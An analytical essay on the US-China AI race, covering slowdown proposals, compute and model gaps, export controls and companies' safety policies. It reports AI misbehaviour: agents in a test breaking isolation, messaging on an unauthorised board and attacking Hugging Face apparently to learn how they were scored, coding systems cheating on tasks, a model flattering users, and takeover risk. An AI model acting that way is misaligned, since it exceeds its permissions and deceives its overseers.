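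Kokotajlo still slightly prefers the original. Governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. New kinds of AI are also more likely to break existing safety methods than larger numbers of a familiar kind. And plentiful compute would let companies choose safer designs, even if those designs needed ten times as much compute.

### A better algorithm

Plan A assumes that dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. Some readers think researchers will eventually find a method efficient enough to avoid that need, and that publishing research will help them find it. One commenter on the announcement wanted nearly the opposite of Plan A, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they learned. The United States has kept some radar and nuclear research secret for decades, so such rules are possible.

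Kokotajlo thinks they would have some benefits, and he is open to them if politicians are ever willing. But they would restrict free speech and make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Another commenter argued that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the efficient method, each could run it secretly on a few chips, and neither could trust the other not to.

The authors also doubt that such a discovery is likely. A reply in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden leaps that need far less compute than the leading models use have been rare, and that there would need to be some reason to expect much more effort to find them under Plan A. But the plan provides such a reason, because by the mid-2030s it has a huge population of AI researchers as good as the best humans, some thinking a hundred times faster. They would work under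 supervision and mostly on safety, but safety research often teaches people how to build better AI. How rarely human researchers have made such leaps may not tell us much about how often these AIs would.

Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks the deal is too easy to cheat on should be even more frightened of having no deal. His team imagines the Chinese government hiding smuggled chips under a hydroelectric dam. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies, which have far more, could do it in a few months. This is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that Plan A would work if 100,000 chips were enough. The team says its model of secret projects needs more research.

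### If superintelligence is far away

Kokotajlo has two main reasons for thinking it is near. The first is that METR, an organisation that tests AI, found that the length of coding task AI can do alone, measured by how long a person would take, had been growing exponentially for years. The trend seems to have sped up since *AI 2027*, though METR's tests have become too easy to show this clearly. The second is revenue. AI that could do nearly every job might earn $40 trillion a year, and if Anthropic's recent growth continued, Anthropic would earn $10 trillion in two years. He doesn't expect that growth to continue, so I put more weight on the evidence about tasks.

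Alexander wrote that if AI produces only a few nice inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that it would matter, because the world would have given up some of the benefits of AI to avoid a danger that did not exist. One of them mentioned the writers who see AI as a "normal technology" and think the best preparations for it are quite different.

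The slowdown would be a smaller sacrifice than it first appears. A ban on intelligence explosions takes nothing away if none was going to happen. People would also keep the AI they already had, and Kokotajlo thinks businesses would need 20 years to make full use of it even if progress stopped completely. He expects the monitoring equipment to cost a few billion dollars to develop and to add 1 per cent or less to the price of a data centre. But the slowdown would still be a lot to ask of someone who thinks superintelligence is 50 years away, because companies would lose six months of development and their trade secrets, and both countries would have put their new data centres within reach of a rival.

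### Regulating at home first

Within weeks of publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo wished he had written part of it differently. In the scenario, the United States does little to slow its own companies until China agrees to do the same. Richard Ngo, another critic of the plan, argued that domestic worries about AI might drive policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo concluded from this that the scenario was "too DC-brained". It relied on Washington's assumption that America can't regulate AI unless China does too, when many Americans already wanted regulation regardless.

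He now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. China would have more reason to believe an American president who had already made some sacrifices. Starting at home would also protect against a breakthrough during the negotiations. He thinks it would let China catch up only slightly, because Chinese companies get so many of their ideas from American ones, by imitation, spying and distillation, that slowing America down would slow China down as well.

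AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* turns this into four tentative options. It appeared a week after AI company employees published a letter asking the government to help make it possible to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter has more than 1,300 signatures, according to IFP.

The simplest option is a temporary halt, during which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. A milder rule would require them to use perhaps 70 per cent of it for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which they would have to publish. An inspector would not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute to make its AI more capable would have to share the results with its competitors.

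The government could instead let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. That would delay the point when an AI could sabotage the research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The rule would restrict companies most if AI began improving very fast, so people who don't expect that should object to it less.

The authors think the best option, if the government could carry it out well, would be to limit risk itself, as judged by several independent assessors with full access to each company. In their example, racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could cut this to around 40 per cent while keeping America ahead of China. That works out at roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, which over a year and a half would give a combined risk of about 42 per cent. The authors acknowledge that this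 is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The example also shows how much they think America could gain by acting alone, and how much danger would remain. Kokotajlo's 15 per cent for Plan A is far lower, so he still wants the deal with China. Amodei, by contrast, opposed an American pause in his December post unless China joined. They disagree mainly about how much China depends on American research. A company that copies its rival can keep gaining for a while after the rival slows down, so America would probably lose some of its lead before China slowed much.

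## Whether the United States has a lead it can keep, and whether China is racing

Kokotajlo thinks that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, while Amodei expects China to carry on. Who is right depends on how far ahead the United States is and on how Chinese companies have stayed so close. The size of the lead varies greatly by measure. In late 2026, the best American models were several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, the United States had seven to nine times as much compute, and Nvidia was producing about 25 times as much new computing power as Huawei, but China was ahead in electricity.

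### A few months in models

Researchers usually measure how far a model is behind by how long ago the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, reached its current score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, 177 days. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so the lag of open models is a fair guide to the lag of Chinese ones.

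Other measures give a longer lag. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three of the tests that had them try to hack into simulated networks. Anthropic's model dates from June and Moonshot's from October, a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a wider index of hacking ability and reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the China analyst Dan Wang puts the American lead in models generally at six to nine months.

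Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally.

Raw scores are an even less reliable guide, because a lag of a few months can look tiny on a test that every good model passes and huge on one that the best models have only just begun to pass. In July 2026 the American and British governments tested Kimi K3 on hacking. It scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Yet Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, matched an American model from June on the British tests.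 Stanford researchers quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

None of these comparisons covers unreleased models. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, so at least one American laboratory had something more advanced than its public models. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too.

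### Seven to nine times the compute

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China (including chips China makes itself), a ratio of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Nobody knows the Chinese total precisely, partly because so many of the chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

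The gap between the United States and China is wider for their biggest data centres than for their total computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use, and then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

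Their range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. But Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad, so the size of the largest site in China does not limit what they can train.

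The gap in new chips is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output is equivalent to 23 million H100s and Huawei's to 880,000, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. It has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Huawei had only about half of the domestic industry's sales in 2025, but doubling Huawei's figure would still leave China below a tenth of Nvidia's output.

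China's advantage in electricity is almost as large. Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. In 2025 alone China added more than 540 gigawatts, over 3,000 times what the computers at Horinger use. Much of this is solar and wind power, which rarely runs at full capacity, but a lack of power is clearly not what keeps Horinger small. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that the electricity boom could help China narrow the gap. The added power can help only once China has the chips to use it. American companies have the chips but increasingly complain that they cannot get the power to run them.

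### Why the model gap is so much smaller

By a rough calculation, the gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which is less than the national ratio because so many companies share the American total. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the Chinese laboratory should be about 0.9 years, or 11 months, behind (4^0.9 ≈ 3.5). The national ratio of nine to one would imply a lag of about 19 months. Most measured lags are between three and nine months.

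So Chinese laboratories are doing better than their compute alone would predict. One reason is that ideas spread. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the forecasts in *AI 2027*, points out that companies learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and can find out a lot about a model by talking to it. A follower also avoids repeating the leader's failed experiments. Another reason is that a shortage of chips has made Chinese engineers unusually keen on efficiency. For example, they rely heavily on designs in which only part of the model processes each word, and DeepSeek developed a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts.

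It is harder to say how much Chinese models owe to distillation. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steadiness of China's lag reveals the copying, because if each Chinese release follows a few months of training on American models' answers, China will always be a few months behind. Without distillation, it says, "America's lead might be far larger than seven months". But the lag would also be steady if Chinese laboratories were learning from published research, or if compute in both countries were growing at the same rate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who described China's aims to a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), takes distillation seriously but thinks it can improve a model only so far. He points to Chinese research that American scientists recognise as original.

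Benchmarks compare each country's best model, while compute limits how many copies of that model can work at once. China could be three months behind in model quality and still be able to run only a ninth as many AI workers as the United States. If AI matters mainly because large numbers of AI workers do research or run factories, the compute gap matters more than the quality gap.

### What export controls delayed and what they spurred

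The export controls have made it harder for Chinese laboratories to get large amounts of compute, and Chan thinks this has slowed them in the near term. The AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. The limits on chipmaking equipment may have done more lasting damage. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC to roughly half of TSMC's transistor density through 2030.

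Enforcement of chip export controls has been poor. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 per cent, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. DeepSeek is planning a large order of Huawei chips for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's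 *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible.

The 41 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the controls had removed the main competitor. A company can gain a large share of an undersupplied market without making many chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei still can't meet demand at home and has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide.

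Chan thinks the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. Scott Alexander replies, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that China has long wanted independence in chips and would buy American chips while developing its own. Both are guessing about what China would have done without controls. Chan's account of the history partly supports Alexander, since Beijing set ambitious chip targets in 2014, well before the main American restrictions. But Chan also describes how the restrictions turned those ambitions into a national emergency.

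Either way, the controls have delayed China, which is compatible with Brundage's view that advanced Chinese AI is inevitable. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to American ones. Alexander thinks China could compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and would probably then pull ahead, because it builds factories and power stations quickly.

The United States could also lose its lead much sooner by selling advanced chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that sales of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

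### What China is trying to build

Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". They want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, which is the purpose of the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the same commission that recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI, describes how open models help. Chinese companies give them away or charge very little, so more people use and adapt them, and the companies learn from the results.

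The spending fits this account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing's efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia's chips also fit it. If Beijing thought the best model would decide the balance of power, it would probably not let Chinese companies publish their models' weights for Americans to download.

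Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alexander considers DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, one of the few influential people in China who believe in superintelligence. But DeepSeek has far less money than the big American companies, and Alexander thinks the state would have to lead a building boom on the American scale. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States.

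Some evidence suggests that China may be pursuing AGI. Chan compares its drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project, and a patient government that wanted superintelligence later would build chips first. China's armed forces have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. The emphasis on factories and robots is also ambiguous. Wang writes that some Chinese researchers believe putting AI into robots is a better route to general intelligence than building ever-larger models, so state funding for robots might also be funding for AGI, even if the state doesn't call it that.

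The AI Futures Project expected China to start pooling its compute in a single national project in 2026. There is no public sign of this, and DeepSeek's plan for its own data centre suggests that companies are still building separately. A secret project is possible, but it would have to take chips from companies that were already short of them.

Official Chinese statements show that officials have at least considered the danger of losing control of AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published an AI safety framework that considers whether AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Chinese companies' practice is less reassuring, since American government testers have found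 that users can get around the safeguards of Chinese models more easily than those of American models.

Beijing might not agree to slow down, even if Chinese officials are concerned about AI. *America First*, a newsletter post about whether America could slow AI alone, notes that Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI. They might see a treaty that froze development while America was ahead as one of those injustices.

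The public evidence shows China's government competing hard to spread AI and make its own chips, and a few companies pursuing AGI with limited resources. It does not show a state drive for superintelligence. That could change quickly if China's leaders came to believe what Aschenbrenner believes, and treating the contest as a race might help persuade them.

### What the gap does to the arguments

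The US lead in models is too small for the dominance strategy. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years and Anthropic wants at least one, but the longest measured lag is ten months. However, a small lead also makes slowing down look more dangerous, because a six-month pause might use up most of it.

Parrack argues that the American compute lead makes it feasible to slow down. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. On that basis, an American laboratory with models no better than its Chinese rival's could keep pace using less than a third of its compute and devote the rest to safety and security. He recognises that this becomes harder if China pools its compute and American companies do not. A hawk could accept the same calculation and use all the compute to pull away, so a large lead makes restraint easier but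 also makes dominance look more achievable.

Copying matters as much as the size of the lead. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models, releasing better models sooner gives them better ones to copy, and American companies cannot get far ahead just by developing models faster. The companies would have to protect their models. An American slowdown would also slow China, as Kokotajlo says. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign model comes from American ones, which nobody has done reliably. Because Chinese laboratories also innovate on their own, they would probably continue to advance during an American pause, but more slowly than now.

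China's aims weaken the claim that the United States must race because China is already racing to superintelligence. But they don't make an agreement easy, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to let in inspectors to prevent it. If AGI is only a few years away, the United States will probably still have far more compute than China when it arrives. If AGI comes after 2035, China may have more, and the United States would do better to negotiate before then.

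### What safety rules would cost the lead

Alexander tried to estimate how much safety laws would shorten the American lead. He started with an American compute advantage of ten to one, which he thought was worth one to two years. He looked at the bills under discussion when he wrote, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They mainly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

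He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do this kind of testing, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the cost of the run. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce an advantage of 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1.

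If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, a 2 per cent increase in costs shortens that lead by about three to six days. Alexander compares this with a proposal to sell China advanced Nvidia chips, which could have cut the advantage to about two to one. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months.

His conclusion would hold even if some of his estimates were far off. If rules added 10 per cent to costs, they would take two weeks to a month off the lead. He may also overestimate how much lead time extra compute provides, since the measured lag in models is shorter than he assumed, but in that case the rules would reduce the lead by even less. Serious damage to the lead would take something like ten separate rules, each adding 10 per cent, which together would multiply costs by 2.6 and take off five to ten months.

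The weaker assumption is that rules add expense rather than delay. A company can't shorten a compulsory wait by spending more. If American companies had to hold each model for 30 days before release and Chinese companies did not, the wait would cut the 93-day lag that Raschka measured by almost a third. This reduction would happen only once, because each new model would be 30 days late and the delays would not add up. Delaying a company's own use of its models could reduce the lag more.

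Alexander also left out any rule that would make America slow down alone, because most people who wanted a pause wanted China to join it. The AI Futures Project has since proposed a temporary American halt and other limits on AI research, which would cost far more than 2 per cent. His estimate is good evidence that disclosure and testing laws will not make America lose its lead, but it does not support those stronger measures.

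Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their unreleased model weights, which could make theft harder, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Parrack adds that carelessness also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. Rules might not have prevented all of that delay, but by Alexander's figures, preventing only a few days of it would make up for the time the rules take.

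## Whether racing makes accidents and misuse more likely

The critics object to racing mainly because they think it makes developers careless. A careless developer is more likely to lose control of its AI, or to release a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Scott Alexander estimates that current safety laws would shorten American companies' lead by only a few days. This is a reason to doubt the critics' argument, since developers gain little by skipping precautions that delay them so little. The critics are right only if serious safety work would slow developers far more than those laws do, and developers skip it when rivals are close.

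People who write about AI races often assume that racing makes both accidents and misuse more likely. Even *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper arguing that racing is against a country's own interests, calls it a "central assumption" that racing increases various risks.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which precautions slow developers down. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

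Enmity is how much a team would mind a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know how capable the others are, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is:

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The leader's care is limited by its lead, the difference in capability between it and the runner-up, because the runner-up could win by being reckless enough. Call the leader's safety s, its lead d and the enmity e. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, but the runner-up values that success at only 1 − e, compared with 1 for its own. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − d > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > d/e.

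The model measures leads and precautions on the same scale, so a lead of 1 is enough to allow complete safety. If complete safety would take two years of extra work, a six-month lead is 0.25 and an 18-month lead is 0.75. The chance of disaster is then as follows.

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead | 75% | 50% |
| 18-month lead | 25% | 0% |

This supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, since the longer lead is much safer at either level of enmity. But it also supports the critics, because halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. If a country doubled its lead by methods that also doubled its rival's enmity, as export controls and sabotage might, it would be no safer than before.

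The result also depends on how long the safety research takes. Kokotajlo doubts that even ten years would be enough if humans did all of it. If it took ten years, an 18-month lead would count as only 0.15, and the chance of disaster would be 85 per cent at an enmity of 1 and 70 per cent at 0.5.

The model can't show that racing causes accidents, because it assumes that precautions slow teams down. It also assumes that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome, which Adler denies, and that the teams judge the danger correctly. A team that underestimated the danger would take less care than the formula predicts.

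The model fits loss of control better than misuse, because it assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, while a terrorist can use an AI system from the company in third place. The leader's precautions, however strict, protect the public from misuse only until a careless follower catches up. If the follower is six months behind, everyone else has six months to repair their software or prepare for a biological attack.

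### Close rivals and distant ones

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each must decide whether to use it now or wait until it knows how to use it safely. A country that is far behind has little to gain from risking early use, so it waits. A trailing country that is only moderately hostile to its rival also waits, at least until it has caught up. In both cases an unequal race is safer than a close one.

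If the two countries are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, its catching up reduces the danger to both. While it is behind, it is willing to cut corners on safety because it has little hope of winning otherwise.

China in late 2026 could be a follower of this kind, with models several months behind the American ones and far less compute. If so, a slightly longer American lead might make China more reckless, and only a much longer one would persuade it to give up. Aschenbrenner wants that much longer lead, while Kokotajlo would let China catch up. Either approach could be safer than keeping the present gap. But a government takes such risks only if it thinks it is in a race it must win, and the public evidence doesn't show that Beijing thinks so.

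In the same model, safety research can make everyone less safe. Suppose a weapon has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and both countries consider it too dangerous to deploy. If research lowers the chance to 10 per cent and they then deploy it, the risk of disaster from the weapon rises from zero to 10 per cent. Safety research still helps when the countries would have deployed the weapon anyway, which is more likely when they are hostile to each other.

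Companies may also race because they expect their rivals to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and disaster becomes more likely as AI gets further ahead of what they know how to make safe. When the danger is moderate, it is stable for both companies to race or for both to hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. This supports Futerman's complaint that people who describe a race as inevitable help to create it. Faster progress in safety makes restraint more likely, but in one version of the model racing remains stable even when safety improves almost as fast as the maximum speed of AI development.

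Few experiments have tested whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

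The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they weren't. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of an unsafe move were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

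This is roughly what the critics would expect, but someone should repeat the experiment, because the researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. Also, the setbacks hurt only the player who took the risks. People might be more careful, or less, if a mistake could ruin both players.

### What companies have done

AI companies usually say how long outsiders had to test a new model. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage writes that by 2025 this was typically a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

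Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, because companies get better at testing with practice. Brundage accepts that this partly explains why tests have become shorter. But he argues that if it explained everything, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people caught coding systems from Anthropic and others cheating on their tasks. These are only examples, and nobody seems to have counted such faults over time. Companies were also releasing more models to more people, who would have found more faults even if testing had stayed just as good.

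Adler's experience at OpenAI gives the critics mixed support. Competition would explain why companies left only days for testing. But it can't explain why OpenAI hadn't used the tests for flattery, which were quick and almost free. Some carelessness has other causes and would continue if the race stopped.

Brundage thinks companies also cut corners on security. He cites a RAND study which found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most skilled state hackers, although some of the companies expected to build extremely capable AI sooner than that. Competition probably makes this worse, since security work takes time away from building the next model. But even a company with no competitors would find it hard to stop a determined foreign government.

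The companies' own safety policies are better evidence, because they say how the companies will respond to rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles its most dangerous models. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

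The clause has some logic, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if a terrorist can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its own conditions.

Anthropic used to promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped this promise in February 2026. One of its executives told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

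This is the most direct evidence for the critics' claim, because a company that had built its reputation on safety cited competition as one reason for weakening a safety promise. But competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to grow. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that kind of pressure.

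Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the newest version on Anthropic's website on 2 December. It contains different promises for what it calls highly capable models, roughly AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic clearly has a significant lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and it can't. But if a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

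These promises are close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, which is that a developer with a long lead takes precautions and one with a reckless rival just behind it doesn't commit to them. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. If one company retreats from its commitments, others could find it easier to do the same.

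### Failures and restraint in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

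The break-in shows that a leading company could fail to contain its own AI, but not that a race was to blame. METR investigated what the agents did, which doesn't reveal whether OpenAI had skimped on isolation to save time. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, but a company with no rivals could have inadequate safeguards too. Evidence of competitive pressure would be something like a record of engineers asking for another month to secure the test and managers refusing because a rival was about to release a model. Without such evidence, the incident is much better support for the view that AI is hard to control than for the view that racing makes people control it badly.

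Companies also restricted releases in 2026 despite competing hard. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. It didn't offer a model of that class to the public until June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

That restraint cost Anthropic about two months of sales to the public. But waiting may have been fairly easy, because the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Aschenbrenner could cite the restraint as a small example of a developer using its lead for safety.

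Moonshot had no lead to give up for safety, but it still removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). A company that cared only about catching up would not have done this. But the reduction was modest, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot then published the weights, so other people can retrain the model and Moonshot can't withdraw it.

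On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Earlier that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. A pause in releases reduces the risk of misuse by the public. It does less to prevent loss of control, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, and Adler thinks this internal use may be the riskiest moment.

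Amodei argues that competition can reward this kind of care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he would naturally like to believe that his company improves the others. In the same essay, he calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that a company at the front speeds up everyone else.

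Cases like these show that companies can be careful in a race. The critics could still be right that racing makes people less careful on average, since the companies might have held back more often without rivals. It is hard to say how much difference competition makes, because nobody can observe the same industry without it.

### Companies and countries

Nearly all of this evidence is about companies. In their policies, OpenAI and Anthropic referred to other developers in general and didn't single out Chinese ones. If OpenAI cuts a test short because Anthropic is about to release a model, an agreement with China won't give OpenAI more time to test. A law that made every American company test for a month would help, even if China had no such law.

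The number of competitors also affects the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and skill varies as much as caution can, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. That is a point in favour of Aschenbrenner's plan to combine the American laboratories in one national project, provided that China doesn't respond by racing harder.

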